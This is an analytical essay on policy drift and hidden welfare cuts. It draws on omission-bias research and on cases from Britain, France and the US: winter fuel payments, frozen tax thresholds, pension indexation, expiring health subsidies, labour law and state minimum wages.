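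Those respondents compared the endings side by side, which voters can rarely do with an eroded benefit and an identical one that the government has cut. Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020) with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending of each story. They published their plan before collecting the data, which made it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

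The bias was still there, but it was much smaller. Immorality ratings for acts and omissions differed by a little under half a standard deviation, compared with the 1.2 to 1.5 that Jamison and colleagues calculated from the original results. When John went on to win the match, people condemned his behaviour in both cases, rating it 78 out of 100 for immorality if he had recommended the dressing and 64 if he had kept quiet.

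They also saw omissions as less intentional and, slightly less clearly, as having less to do with the result. That should help politicians who let a benefit erode, since it is already hard to prove that they wanted it to shrink. The experiment's second story is a less clean comparison because a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or tells them nothing, so some of the extra disapproval may be for the lie.

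*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average effect of about the same size, 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77. There was some sign that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for people's own decisions.

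Judgements and decisions both matter in drift. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The Omission Strategy*, argued that researchers should distinguish people's own choices from their judgements of what others do, because the two may have different causes. A voter deciding how much to blame a senator for inaction is judging someone else's omission, while the senator is making her own choice and may avoid acting because she fears regret or expects voters to be lenient.

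John has no particular duty to look after Lendl's health, but many people think a government has a duty to maintain its own programmes. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments on how relationships such as friendship or authority affect these judgements. According to Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), one finding was that people blamed a superior much more than an employee for the same harmful action. Yeung and colleagues also saw signs that a person's responsibilities affect the size of omission bias, though they had too few studies to be confident. Voters may therefore judge a minister who neglects a pension more harshly than they would judge John for keeping quiet.

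Omission bias seems to be distinct from loss aversion. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students to compare two investors who end up with the same result, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. Each would have done better with the other choice. About 68 per cent of the students thought that the investor who kept the shares would feel better, and the figure was the same whether both investors had made money or both had lost it. If omission bias came from people giving extra weight to losses, it should have been stronger when the investors had lost money.

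Baron and Ritov also describe an earlier experiment in which they tested a situation much like drift. People normally prefer the status quo, but keeping it normally requires no action. When people in the experiment had to act to preserve the status quo, they favoured doing nothing and letting it go. An unindexed benefit is in the same position, because legislators have to act to preserve its real value.

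Loss aversion may reappear when somebody proposes an update. Baron and Ritov suggest that people often use the result of doing nothing as their reference point and weigh the losses from acting more heavily than the gains. Suppose inflation has taken 20 from a benefit and a government proposes to restore it by raising a taxpayer's bill by 20. Measured from the eroded level, the recipient's gain scores 14 and the taxpayer's loss scores −31. If the recipient still measured from the old real value, she would instead see the increase as recovery from a loss. After a long freeze, people may see restoring an old protection as an expensive new favour.

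### Telling the explanations apart

A long freeze is a poor test of these explanations because they all predict that it will provoke little resistance. Other ways of reducing a benefit are better for telling the explanations apart.

| Change | Does a current recipient's nominal payment fall? | Does the legislature act? | Is there a vote or date to rally around? | What should soften resistance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
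| Cut for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | None of these mechanisms |
| Cut for future claimants only | No | Yes | Yes | Newcomers never had the old level |
| Vote to suspend indexation | No | Yes | Yes | Money illusion |
| Temporary benefit expires without renewal | Yes | No | Yes | Omission bias |
| Unindexed benefit stays frozen | No | No | No | All of them |

A vote to suspend indexation is especially useful for separating two explanations, because legislators act but the nominal payment doesn't fall. People should accept it fairly calmly if they mainly object to seeing that payment fall, but resist it almost as strongly as an ordinary cut if they mainly need a vote and somebody to blame. The expiry of a temporary benefit is the opposite case, since legislators do nothing and recipients still see their payment drop. However, the expiry date is known, so people can prepare, and Kahneman and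 colleagues thought that explicitly temporary terms might never become a reference point.

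## Do governments and voters behave as the theory predicts?

The theory predicts that governments wanting to reduce a protection will prefer methods people don't notice, and that voters will punish open cuts more than slow erosion. When checked against real reforms, the first prediction has held up fairly well. The evidence for the second is mixed. Two of the fiercest recent fights over welfare were about a pension increase that was too small and a subsidy that expired, neither of which was an open cut.

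### How governments make cuts

In *Policy instruments and welfare state reform* (2018), Jensen, Arndt and colleagues tested the first prediction against the 1,030 changes that Britain, Denmark, Finland and Germany made to their pension and unemployment laws between 1974 and 2014. For each change, they recorded whether it expanded or reduced people's rights and which of 13 parts of the programme it altered.

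They then ranked the 13 parts by how easily an ordinary person would notice a change. The nominal amount of the benefit and the qualifying age came at the top. The indexation rule and the "assessment base", the part of past earnings used to calculate a benefit, came at the bottom. A pensioner will notice at once if her monthly payment falls, but if it rises by 2 per cent when the old rule would have given her 3, she may never realise that the government has taken anything away.

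The table pools the figures for the four countries.

| Part of the programme | Pension expansions | Pension cuts | Unemployment expansions | Unemployment cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal amount | 48% | 15% | 34% | 23% |
| Qualifying age | 9% | 19% | 2% | 4% |
| Work and training rules | 1% | 1% | 13% | 32% |
| Indexation rule | 5% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Assessment base | 10% | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| Other parts | 27% | 35% | 44% | 32% |

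Nearly half of the pension expansions raised the nominal amount, but only 15 per cent of the pension cuts lowered it. Changes to indexation or the assessment base made up 30 per cent of the pension cuts and 15 per cent of the expansions. The contrast is weaker for unemployment benefits, which are less popular than pensions because most people expect to grow old but many never expect to lose their jobs. British governments did little to hide their cuts to unemployment benefits, almost two-thirds of which lowered the amount or imposed stricter work rules.

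These figures fit the theory, but governments seem to make their generosity visible more consistently than they hide their cuts. About a third of pension cuts affected the amount or the qualifying age, the two most visible parts of the programme. Slightly fewer affected the two least visible parts.

The formal tests gave similar results. Jensen and colleagues used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 when two things are unrelated to 1 when one completely determines the other. For pensions, the association between a reform's direction and its visibility was 0.43 in Denmark and between 0.22 and 0.28 in the other countries. In a separate model, the odds of falling into a more visible category were about twice as high for pension expansions as for pension cuts. For unemployment benefits, the odds were only about a third higher for expansions, and the difference was not statistically significant by the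 usual standard.

Jensen and colleagues expected the clearest pattern in Britain, where one party usually governs alone and voters know whom to blame. But the association for pensions was about as weak in Britain as in Germany, so fear of blame can't explain all the differences between countries. Programme design matters too. Germany ties benefits to past contributions, which gives its governments more technical rules to adjust.

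The researchers acknowledged that ranking visibility is a matter of judgement, but their results changed little when they moved two of the 13 parts at random into neighbouring categories. One of their examples, Britain's 1995 law raising women's pension age from 60 to 65, counts as a clearly visible cut. But the increase only began in 2010, and many of the women affected later campaigned for compensation, saying nobody had told them in time. Pierson had anticipated this problem and wanted researchers to separate cuts that take effect immediately from those that take effect years later, as Jensen, Wenzelburger and Zohlnhöfer (2019) pointed out in *Dismantling the Welfare State? after Twenty-five years*.

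A more serious limitation for the study of drift is that the dataset contains only changes in the law. If a government leaves an unindexed benefit alone for 20 years, the dataset records nothing. The study therefore shows that governments favour less visible laws when they cut popular benefits, but it doesn't show whether they would rather pass no law at all. Hacker had made the same complaint about earlier research on retrenchment.

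### Weakening an indexation rule

Pierson regarded a change to indexation as a prime example of a hidden cut. *Dismantling by default* (Green-Pedersen, Christiansen and colleagues, 2012) examines the indexation of social benefits in four countries, and Jensen and colleagues cite it among the evidence that politicians sometimes avoid blame in this way.

Changes to indexation made up only 11 per cent of the pension cuts in the 1,030 reforms, but this count understates their importance. Once a government weakens an index, its savings grow every year without further cuts. If a pension rises by one percentage point less than inflation each year, it loses about 18 per cent of its real value in 20 years, but the dataset counts the index change as a single cut.

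It is uncertain how long cuts made through indexation stay quiet. According to *Who governs pension indexation* (2026), researchers have presented indexation as an effective tool for "quiet retrenchment" but lacked long-term comparative studies. *Pensions, purchasing-power risk, inflation and indexation*, an OECD working paper, found that governments in rich countries had frequently overridden the indexation rules in their own laws.

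Spain's experience suggests a limit to the theory. A reform in 2013 replaced the link to prices with a formula that took account of the pension system's finances and guaranteed a rise of at least 0.25 per cent a year. Pensions rose by that minimum each year from 2014 to 2017. Pensioners lost nothing at first because there was little inflation until 2017. Once prices started rising by about 2 per cent a year, pensions lost purchasing power, and by early 2018 large crowds of pensioners were protesting in Spanish cities. The government raised pensions by more than the formula required that year. *Public wage and pension indexation in the euro area* (Checherita-Westphal, 2022) records that Spain then restored price indexation by law from 2022.

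People in Spain objected even though the nominal payment never fell, contrary to what money illusion would predict. The tiny increase was the same every year, so it was easy to remember and to compare with the inflation rate in the news. A formula that produced a different number each year might have lasted longer.

Governments can also add to pensions outside the formula. The OECD reports that Hungary sped up the introduction of a 13th monthly payment and that Poland introduced a 14th. This fits the four-country data, in which governments prefer to be generous in ways people notice. Ministers get little credit for an automatic increase, but pensioners will almost certainly notice an extra month's pension.

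### Do voters punish open cuts?

Pierson assumed that voters would punish a government for cutting benefits. Several later studies found no consistent evidence of this in election results. In their 2019 review, Jensen and colleagues gave two reasons why the punishment might be weak. Many voters accept some cuts for the sake of a stable economy, and people who dislike a government's social policy may still vote for it because of its leader, their party loyalty or some other issue.

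The same review mentions a 2017 study by Lee and colleagues as an exception. They compared government popularity in Britain and Denmark with actual reforms, and found that governments lost about as much support after cuts as they gained after expansions. This does not fit well with the explanation based on loss aversion, which implies that a cut should lose a government more support than an equally large expansion gains. The finding also suggests that earlier researchers may have missed how voters punish cuts because governments often cut one benefit and raise another in the same year.

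Voters may punish cuts only weakly because they don't mind them much, or because governments hide them well, which is how Jensen and colleagues interpreted the pattern in 2018. Election results alone can't separate these explanations, because politicians choose which cuts to make openly. If they choose only those they expect voters to tolerate, the open cuts that researchers observe will look safe even though others would have lost many votes. Jensen and colleagues proposed testing whether the loss of votes depends on the method a government uses, which they could not do with their own data.

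The 2019 review found convincing evidence that policymakers mostly act as though cuts could seriously hurt them at the next election. The perceived risk may be enough to make them look for less visible methods, even if they overestimate the danger.

### Winter fuel payments in Britain

Britain's winter fuel payment, which helps pensioners with their heating bills, is an unusually useful case because inflation eroded it before the government openly cut it. The standard amount has been £200 per household since 2000, apart from temporary top-ups, and households with someone aged 80 or over have received £300 since 2003. Consumer prices rose by roughly 80 per cent between 2000 and 2024, so by 2024 £200 bought what about £110 had bought in 2000. No government restored the lost value, and none got into serious trouble over it.

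In July 2024 the new Labour government announced that only pensioners on means-tested benefits would keep the payment. About 10 million people stood to lose it, and the Treasury expected to save around £1.5 billion a year. The House of Commons upheld the decision that September by 348 votes to 228. Ministers argued that the state pension would rise by more than pensioners were losing, the kind of compensation Pierson thought could reduce resistance. Labour still did badly in the local elections of May 2025, and many of its own politicians blamed the cut. In June the government restored the payment for pensioners with incomes up to £35,000, about 9 million people. In *Grey power, pension reforms and the politics of slow growth in Europe*, Vlandas cited the cut as an example of how even a fairly minor reform can prove untenable.

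To keep its value from 2000, the £200 payment would have needed to rise to about £360 by 2024. Inflation was costing each household about £160 a year by then, not much less than the £200 that most of them lost when the government openly cut the payment. The government reversed that cut in less than a year but has never restored the £160 lost to inflation.

This is good evidence that people resist a cut more than erosion, but other things changed too. The state pension grew faster than prices for much of the period, so many pensioners could afford the gradual loss. The 2024 cut came all at once, soon after a steep rise in energy bills, and some people just above the limit for means-tested help had little money to spare. Labour's reputation may also have mattered, since voters who see the party as the defender of the welfare state could have felt betrayed.

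### Frozen tax thresholds in Britain

The government was meanwhile raising far more money by freezing tax thresholds, with much less political difficulty. British law normally raises income tax thresholds in line with prices unless Parliament decides otherwise. The Conservatives began the present freeze, and the Cyprus Mail's *UK chancellor extends income tax threshold freeze to 2030-31* (2025) reported that Labour extended it in November 2025 by three years, to April 2031.

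Someone who earns £30,000 and pays 20 per cent tax on everything above £12,570 keeps £26,514, ignoring other deductions. If her pay and prices both rise by 20 per cent while the threshold stays frozen, she earns £36,000 and keeps £31,314. Her payslips show 18 per cent more take-home pay, but because prices have risen by 20 per cent, she is about £420 a year worse off at the original prices.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Personal tax and benefits* (2025) estimated that Labour's extension alone would cost an employee paying basic-rate tax £220 in 2030–31, and one paying higher-rate tax £600, in 2025–26 prices. The basic-rate figure is close to a winter fuel payment, and it applies to many more people. Partington's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025) reported that Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), expected the extension to raise £8.3 billion in 2029–30,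 more than five times what the government had hoped to save on winter fuel.

The freeze as a whole has an even larger effect. The OBR forecast that by 2030–31 it would bring 5.2 million more people into income tax and move 4.8 million more to the higher rate, as Partington also reported. The share of taxpayers on the higher or additional rate will rise from 15 per cent in 2021–22 to 24 per cent in 2030–31, according to IBTimes UK's *Income Tax Warning* (2026).

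In October 2026 a new chancellor, John Healey, kept the freeze. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) nevertheless said that the Budget "rejects broad-based tax rises". This was true of the new measures, but the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) still forecasts that taxes will rise from 36.0 per cent of national income in 2025–26 to a record 38.6 per cent in 2031–32. Personal taxes account for more than half of the increase.

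Inflation also makes the freeze harsher than politicians intended, and raises extra revenue that nobody had to vote for. Between March and October 2026 the OBR raised its forecast of inflation in 2027 from 2 to 3.5 per cent. It estimates that an extra percentage point on both earnings and prices brings in about £7 billion a year while thresholds are frozen, roughly £2.5 billion more than if thresholds rose with prices.

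The freeze still required action, though, because governments had to override the normal increase. Even the National Insurance part of the latest extension needs new regulations, which the government planned to introduce in early 2028, according to Deloitte's *Key income tax and National Insurance thresholds to remain frozen*. The freeze most closely resembles a vote to suspend indexation, so people's relative calm about it supports money illusion over the idea that they mainly need a vote to mobilise them.

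But the Conservatives could hardly lead a campaign against a freeze they had started. Earners also attract less sympathy than pensioners worried about heating. Some can recover part of the loss, since the OBR expected workers to bargain for higher wages in response. The muted reaction also does not show that voters approved. Labour became much less popular over this period, and it is impossible to tell how much of that was due to tax.

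Polling can't easily show whether frozen thresholds affect how people vote, because a question about the freeze tells respondents about something they might not have noticed. Most people could say they dislike the freeze even if it doesn't affect their vote.

After failing to cut pensioners' heating payments, the government turned to the state pension's indexation rule. Under the "triple lock", the pension rises each year by whichever is highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. If inflation exceeds earnings growth in one year, the pension rises relative to earnings, and that gain is permanent. In 2026 the government announced an adjusted version that lets earnings catch up. The OBR calculated that if the new rule had applied from 1990 to 2025, pensions would have been 1.4 per cent lower on average than under the existing lock. On a full new state pension of £13,036, that is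 about £180 a year, again close to a winter fuel payment.

The government announced the change together with a plan to expand state-funded social care, combining a hard-to-notice cut with compensation, much as Pierson would have predicted. It is too soon to say whether pensioners will accept it. Reporters and the OBR have described the change in detail, but it will not reduce any pensioner's payment in nominal terms.

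### The French pension increase of January 2025

French law requires pensions to rise with inflation. *Under-indexing certain pensions*, by the French Institute of Public Policies, explains that in the autumn of 2024 Michel Barnier's government proposed a smaller increase for 2025 in its social security bill, which treated smaller and larger pensions differently. Under a compromise that November, all pensioners would have received half of the inflation increase in January, and those with smaller pensions would have received the rest in July.

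Full indexation turned out to mean a rise of 2.2 per cent, so granting half of that would have cost someone with a pension of €1,500 only about €16 a month. No pension would have fallen in nominal terms. Even so, Marine Le Pen made full indexation from January a condition of her party's support. Barnier refused and used a constitutional power to pass the bill without a vote. On 4 December her party joined the left in a motion of no confidence and brought the government down. The plan for under-indexation lapsed, and pensions rose by the full amount in January.

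Under-indexation was visible because the law already required an increase on a fixed date a few weeks away. Pensioners could easily work out what they were about to lose. Opponents could also defend the existing law instead of demanding something new.

Barnier was vulnerable for many other reasons. He had no majority, the left had tabled its own motion against him, and his budget contained large tax rises and spending cuts. Le Pen had already won concessions on other matters, and may have been looking for a reason to vote against him. If so, her choice of pension indexation still matters, because a politician looking for a pretext will choose one that voters care about.

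France's 2019 pension increase is the clearest sign that having a parliamentary majority mattered. Pensions rose by only 0.3 per cent, well below inflation. Pensioners were angry then too, and some joined the yellow vest protests over living costs and taxes. Emmanuel Macron's government later restored full indexation for smaller pensions, but it had a majority and survived. IPP's *Indexing pensions below inflation* (2026) was still simulating the effects of under-indexation in June 2026, after the idea had brought down another government.

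### American health subsidies that expired

In 2021 Congress made subsidies more generous for people who buy insurance through the marketplaces set up by the 2010 Affordable Care Act. It later extended the extra help until the end of 2025. Unless Congress acted again, the subsidies would then return to their old level. About 22 million people received them, and the health research organisation KFF estimated that their average premium payments would rise from $888 to $1,904 a year.

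The Democratic minority refused to support a government spending bill that didn't extend the subsidies. The federal government shut down on 1 October 2025 and stayed shut for 43 days, the longest shutdown up to then. About three-quarters of adults in KFF's polls that autumn wanted Congress to extend the subsidies. In December an extension won 51 votes in the Senate, nine short of the 60 it needed, and the subsidies lapsed.

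The subsidy's expiry caused a fight, even though omission bias should have softened the reaction to Congress merely letting a date pass, and people might have accepted losing extra help that was officially temporary. Recipients had paid the lower premiums for several years, and many could see the new price before the subsidy ended because they began choosing 2026 plans in the autumn.

The fight also suited the Democrats, who wanted to confront Donald Trump's administration on a subject where voters tended to trust them more. The spending bill needed some of their votes, which gave them a way to do so. Without that leverage, they might have protested just as loudly but not shut down the government. The subsidies expired anyway, as Hacker's argument about veto points predicts.

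An expiry date does not always lead to a fight on this scale. In 2011, Britain let a temporary top-up to the winter fuel payment expire, and the standard payment fell from £250 to £200. People complained, but the government didn't reverse the decision. The loss was much smaller than the one facing many Americans, and the opposition couldn't stop it.

### What made these losses visible?

| Change | Did people see a payment fall or a bill jump? | When was the loss due? | Could opponents block other business or remove the government? | Result |
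|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter fuel payment stays at £200 | No | No particular date | No | Still £200 |
| Winter fuel payment restricted | Yes | Winter 2024–25 | No | Mostly reversed |
| British tax thresholds frozen | No | Each April, for years | No | Extended to 2031 |
| French pensions under-indexed | No | 1 January 2025 | Yes | Full increase paid |
| American subsidies expire | Yes | End of 2025 | Yes | Expired after a shutdown |

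In all three of the big fights, people knew roughly when they would lose money and how much. A fall in the nominal payment helps people see this, but the French case shows that it isn't essential. A legal requirement for automatic increases isn't enough on its own either, since Britain's thresholds had one too. French pensioners were expecting a specific increase within weeks, while British governments announced their freezes years ahead and relied on wage growth to push more income over the thresholds.

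These cases can't show how much each condition matters, because they differ in too many ways and the French and American ones are well known because they caused a fight. A fairer test would list all missed increases and expiring benefits, including those nobody contested, and then identify which ones met resistance.

The British tax freeze offers one further clue, because it recently became visible to one group, state pensioners. The full new state pension will be worth £13,036 from April 2027, which is £466 more than the frozen tax-free allowance. A pensioner with no other income would have owed about £93 in tax on it. Healey therefore promised to shield people with incomes up to the value of the full pension, according to Professional Pensions' *Budget 26* (2026). *Autumn Budget 2026* (Flanagan and Jenkin, 2026) reports that he did this through a new allowance for state pensioners, and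 that the same Budget raised smaller allowances for married couples and blind people by 3.5 per cent, in line with inflation. The main allowance stayed at £12,570, so a worker who earns £13,036 will still owe about £93.

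## What happens after a protection has drifted?

Healey's new allowance for pensioners worked around the frozen one without changing it. Responses to drift often take this form, because a rule that legislators can't or won't update still limits what anyone can build around it. Galvin and Hacker developed this idea in 2020 by focusing on the people who lose from drift, whereas much of the earlier research concerned those who gain from it and help it along. They argued that drift pushes the losers to organise and seek remedies, while narrowing the remedies they can use.

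### Why drift both mobilises and constrains

Galvin and Hacker started from four features of drift: the policy stays in force, its effects change, the changes cause new problems, and all of this happens slowly and mostly out of sight.

Because the policy stays in force, supporters who can't get an update through Congress will try a state legislature, a court or a government agency. Whatever they set up there has to fit around the old rule, and each alternative has its own limits. An executive order, for example, applies only to the executive branch.

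Drift is hardest on organisations that grew up around the policy. While the policy worked, it brought them members and money and gave people a reason to defend it. As the policy does less, that support weakens. The organisations can look for new income, recruit different members or find allies in other fields, but if none of that works they will shrink or close.

New problems also create an opening for new groups. People whom the policy no longer helps may find the older organisations too weak, or too attached to the original arrangement, to help much. But Galvin and Hacker stress that the need for an organiser doesn't automatically produce one. A new group has to find money and members that the old groups don't already have, so it tends to form around the people the policy has most obviously left behind. Even when old and new groups share a goal, they may compete for donors or disagree about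 strategy.

The responses are as slow as the drift, because prices, populations and workforces take decades to change. Meanwhile, other policies and organisations may develop around the old rule, and each makes the rule harder to replace cleanly.

### How they chose their cases

Galvin and Hacker applied the argument to four American policies. They chose policies that differed in whether drift had shrunk or expanded their effects, and in whether Congress eventually passed a major reform.

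| | Congress passed a major reform | Stalemate continued |
|---|---|---|
| **Contraction** | Health insurance (Affordable Care Act, 2010) | Labour law |
| **Expansion** | Aid to Families with Dependent Children (replaced in 1996) | Social Security Disability Insurance |

They already knew labour law and health care well, but had to do substantial new research on the other two. In all four they found old groups adapting, new groups forming, and people building new policies around the unchanged one. They also looked briefly at a milder case, the rules on mortgage lending. As late as the 1970s lenders treated women as worse credit risks than men, although more women were earning and there was growing evidence that they were the better risk. Women's organisations that had been working on other issues took up the cause, and in 1974 Congress banned sex discrimination in lending.

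This is useful evidence that drift can provoke an organised response, but it can't show how often that happens. Galvin and Hacker picked long, important and well-studied episodes, and scholars are more likely to study a policy that people have fought over. The $255 death benefit has drifted for decades, and no comparable movement has formed around it, although legislators have proposed increases. In a 2019 draft, Galvin and Hacker described the four cases as only a strong test of whether their argument was plausible. They also accept that drift is never the only cause of the politics that follows it.

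### Labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector workers in the United States the right to form a union and bargain with their employer. By Galvin and Hacker's count, Congress has revised it only twice, most recently in 1959. Unions and their allies tried to get it updated in 1978, in the early 1990s and in 2009. Bills to stop employers from permanently replacing strikers had majority support in both houses in 1992 and 1994, but opponents defeated them with Senate filibusters. The case meets the demanding test for drift, since a workable update was available and organised opponents blocked it.

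The act makes unions organise and bargain one employer at a time, and often one workplace at a time. That suited a car plant with thousands of workers on one site, but it works much less well in fast food, where a union that wins a vote in one restaurant may bargain only for that restaurant's staff, while the owner competes with restaurants that have no union. The act also leaves out farm workers, domestic workers and independent contractors, and the penalties for employers who interfere in union elections are negligible.

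About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions at the peak in the 1940s, compared with 6.4 per cent in 2018. The old statute can't explain the whole decline, since union membership has fallen in most rich countries, including some with very different labour laws. But it helps explain why American workers and their allies have found the decline so hard to reverse.

The act also limits what states can do. The Supreme Court has long read it as barring states from regulating anything it "arguably" covers, along with some matters that Congress meant to leave to market forces. A state can write its own bargaining rules for workers the act excludes, such as public school teachers or farm workers, but not for most private-sector workers, even if its voters want it to.

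States have therefore turned to employment law. Labour law protects workers who act together, while employment law gives individual workers rights, such as a minimum wage or protection from discrimination, that they or a state agency can enforce. State employment laws have multiplied since the 1960s, while private-sector unions have declined.

Unions adapted too. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, created Working America, which campaigns on policy and elections and has more than three million members who pay no dues. The Service Employees International Union organised and funded the Fight for $15, a campaign for higher wages in which most participants did not belong to a union.

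The main new groups are worker centres, community organisations that began by helping low-paid workers, mostly immigrants, whom unions had found hard to organise or whom the law excluded. They help people with problems at work, organise protests and boycotts against bad employers, and press states and cities for better employment laws, but they don't claim to bargain for a whole workforce.

These workarounds have drawbacks. Many union contracts send disputes to private arbitration, which can prevent members from using their rights under state law. Some economists have argued that employment laws weaken the incentive to join a union by giving people for free what a union might have won. The groups also compete for money. Court rulings and state laws have cut the fees that unions can collect from non-members they represent, so unions have less to spend on campaigns like the Fight for $15. Many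 worker centres depend on foundation grants.

The larger problem is that employment laws don't replace the leverage workers get from a union, which lets them withhold their labour together from an employer who needs it. A state law on sick leave entitles a worker to sick leave, but gives her no more power over her pay, her hours or her employer's next decision. Nor do the people who benefit from employment laws automatically have an organisation that can defend those laws. Unlike the erosion of a death benefit by inflation, the drift of labour law has thus weakened the groups with most reason to demand an update.

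### Labour law in 2025 and 2026

The decline in union membership has at least paused. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026), 5.9 per cent of private-sector workers belonged to unions in 2025, the same as in 2024. Among all workers, 10.0 per cent were members, or 14.7 million people, about half the 1983 rate of 20.1 per cent. The 2025 figures are slightly less reliable than usual because the government shutdown stopped the survey in October.

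Federal employees, who bargain under a separate law, faced an open cut. In March 2025 Donald Trump ordered agencies to ignore the contracts and bargaining rights of nearly a million of them, according to Jacobin's *US Union Membership Actually Held Steady in 2025* (2026). The share of federal workers in unions nevertheless rose from 29.9 to 31.1 per cent that year, the largest annual increase since 2011, according to the Economic Policy Institute's press release *Union membership rose in 2025*. This would fit the idea that open cuts mobilise people, although a change of about one percentage point in a small sample is weak evidence. The figures also come from asking people whether they belong to a union, and they can still answer yes after their employer has stopped honouring the contract.

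In the private sector, the text of the 1935 act is fixed, but its effect is now changing through conversion as well as drift. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that applies the act, can change what the act means in practice by overturning its own precedents. In 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, and Law360, a legal news service, expected the board to start reviewing many union-friendly decisions as a result (*Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*). The board then scrapped tests that had given workers some leeway for losing their temper on a picket line, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

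Some workers have responded by not using their rights. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* (December 2026) describes how student workers at Stanford withdrew their petition for a union. The National Labor Relations Board could have used their case to overturn a 2016 decision that recognises the bargaining rights of student workers at all private universities.

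Two California laws have tested how far a state can go. One would let the state labour board take over certain duties if the national board can't perform them. The national board asked a federal court to block the law permanently, arguing that the 1935 act doesn't allow states to do this (Law360, *NLRB Seeks To Permanently Block Calif. Fill-In Law*). The other would stop employers from punishing workers who skip meetings about the employer's political or religious views, which can include its views on unions. In October 2026 a federal appeals court kept that law blocked because it restricted employers' speech. According to Bruenig's *10/30/2026* (2026), a newsletter on labour law, the court didn't need to decide whether the 1935 act also barred it.

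Galvin and Hacker expected labour law to keep drifting until a more left-leaning Democratic Party won a substantial national majority. Democrats won Congress in November 2026, but opponents can still filibuster bills in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass.

### Minimum wages in the states

The federal minimum wage has lost about a third of its value since 2009, but states have been free to respond because the 1938 law that created it expressly allows them to set higher minimums. Thirty states and the District of Columbia now do, and by the Cato Institute's count 62.5 per cent of working-age Americans live in places with a higher minimum.

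Some of these increases came from voters rather than legislators. In 2020 about 61 per cent of Florida's voters approved a gradual rise to $15 an hour, on the same day Trump carried the state. Florida's minimum was then $8.56, and it reached $15 in September 2026, more than twice the federal rate. A ballot measure lets supporters of an update bypass a legislature that won't pass one, but most of the twenty states that still use the federal rate don't allow citizens to propose laws this way.

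Such a victory can also be fragile. In 2024 Missouri's voters approved a $15 minimum wage by 2026, yearly increases tied to prices after that, and paid sick leave. The following year the legislature repealed the sick leave and the yearly increases, so the new rate can now drift like the old one. It could do this because Missouri's measure was an ordinary law, not a constitutional amendment like Florida's. Law360's *Employment Authority* reported after the 2026 elections on a Missouri constitutional amendment that could make it harder for legislators to overturn wage measures.

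States can block repairs as well as make them. When the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, tried to raise the local minimum wage to $10.10 in 2016, the state legislature voided the increase. As a result, many workers across the country have recovered all the protection they lost, while others have recovered none. Each state that raises its own minimum wage reduces the number of people who would gain from a federal increase, which may weaken the pressure for one.

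### When drift starts to hurt its winners

In health care, some of the groups that had resisted reform eventually came to want it, though none of them wanted a national insurance programme. Between 2000 and 2007 the share of workers with insurance from their employer fell by almost 10 percentage points. Insurers were losing business because most small firms had stopped offering cover and most large ones were paying their employees' claims themselves under the ERISA exemption. Hospitals and doctors were treating more people who couldn't pay, and drug companies worried about whether patients could still afford their products.

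Insurers also worried about Medicare for All, which new groups were campaigning for. It would have covered everyone through a public programme and eliminated much of the insurers' business. Older reformers, including many industrial unions, had been trying to shore up employer insurance because they could win it for their members. As that coverage shrank, they had less reason to resist a larger public role.

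ERISA probably prevented Massachusetts from requiring employers to provide insurance, so as a compromise the state required individuals to have it, an idea that conservative policy experts had proposed first. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 used the same approach nationally. It left most employer insurance in place and added subsidies, new marketplaces and a larger Medicaid programme. The number of uninsured people under 65 fell by roughly 20 million between 2010 and 2016. The law did not restore the job-based coverage that people had lost, and many of them now depend on subsidies that Congress can change, as it did when it let the extra subsidies expire at the end of 2025.

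Jacobs and Weaver (2014), in *When Policies Undo Themselves*, called this kind of process self-undermining feedback. A policy can create the conditions for its own replacement, as well as building up its own supporters, which Pierson had emphasised. Jacobs and Weaver proposed three ways a policy can undermine itself. Organised interests may suffer losses they didn't expect, as the insurers and hospitals did. Politicians may turn voters' dislike of losses against the policy. And more alternatives may become available, as happened when Massachusetts showed that its scheme could pass and work.

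Galvin and Hacker point out that drift can break a deadlock even if no legislator changes her mind or loses her seat. Suppose a minimum wage increase can't pass without the vote of one senator, whose ideal minimum is $9 in today's money. If the current minimum is worth $10, she will oppose any increase. If inflation then reduces it to $7, she will prefer anything between $7 and $11 to the current minimum, assuming she dislikes a wage that is $2 too high as much as one that is $2 too low. Supporters who want $14 can now get up to $11, because the amount of erosion also limits the size of the increase she will accept.

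But this only works if the senator wants some minimum wage. A senator who would prefer none gains whenever inflation erodes it, so inflation will never change her mind. Employers who oppose unions are in a similar position on labour law. Galvin and Hacker found that the workarounds had barely changed these employers' calculations, whereas health insurers were losing customers and faced campaigners who wanted to replace them.

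### Programmes that grew

As more families received Aid to Families with Dependent Children, its defenders had to justify a policy that many voters disliked. The National Welfare Rights Organization, founded in 1966, led large protests but went bankrupt in 1975. Groups for women and children lasted longer by finding allies, including some opponents of abortion who feared that limiting benefits for larger families would encourage women to have abortions.

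Critics of the programme organised as well. Robert Rector of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, helped unite religious conservatives worried about the family with conservatives worried about cost. Both sides also tried alternatives in the states. By Bill Clinton's first term, 43 states had federal permission to depart from the usual rules, and some, such as Wisconsin, replaced the programme entirely with one built around work and time limits. These experiments became models for the 1996 law, although Congress probably wouldn't have passed it without the Republican victory of 1994. The reform ended one kind of drift but started another, because the block grant it created has been losing value ever since.

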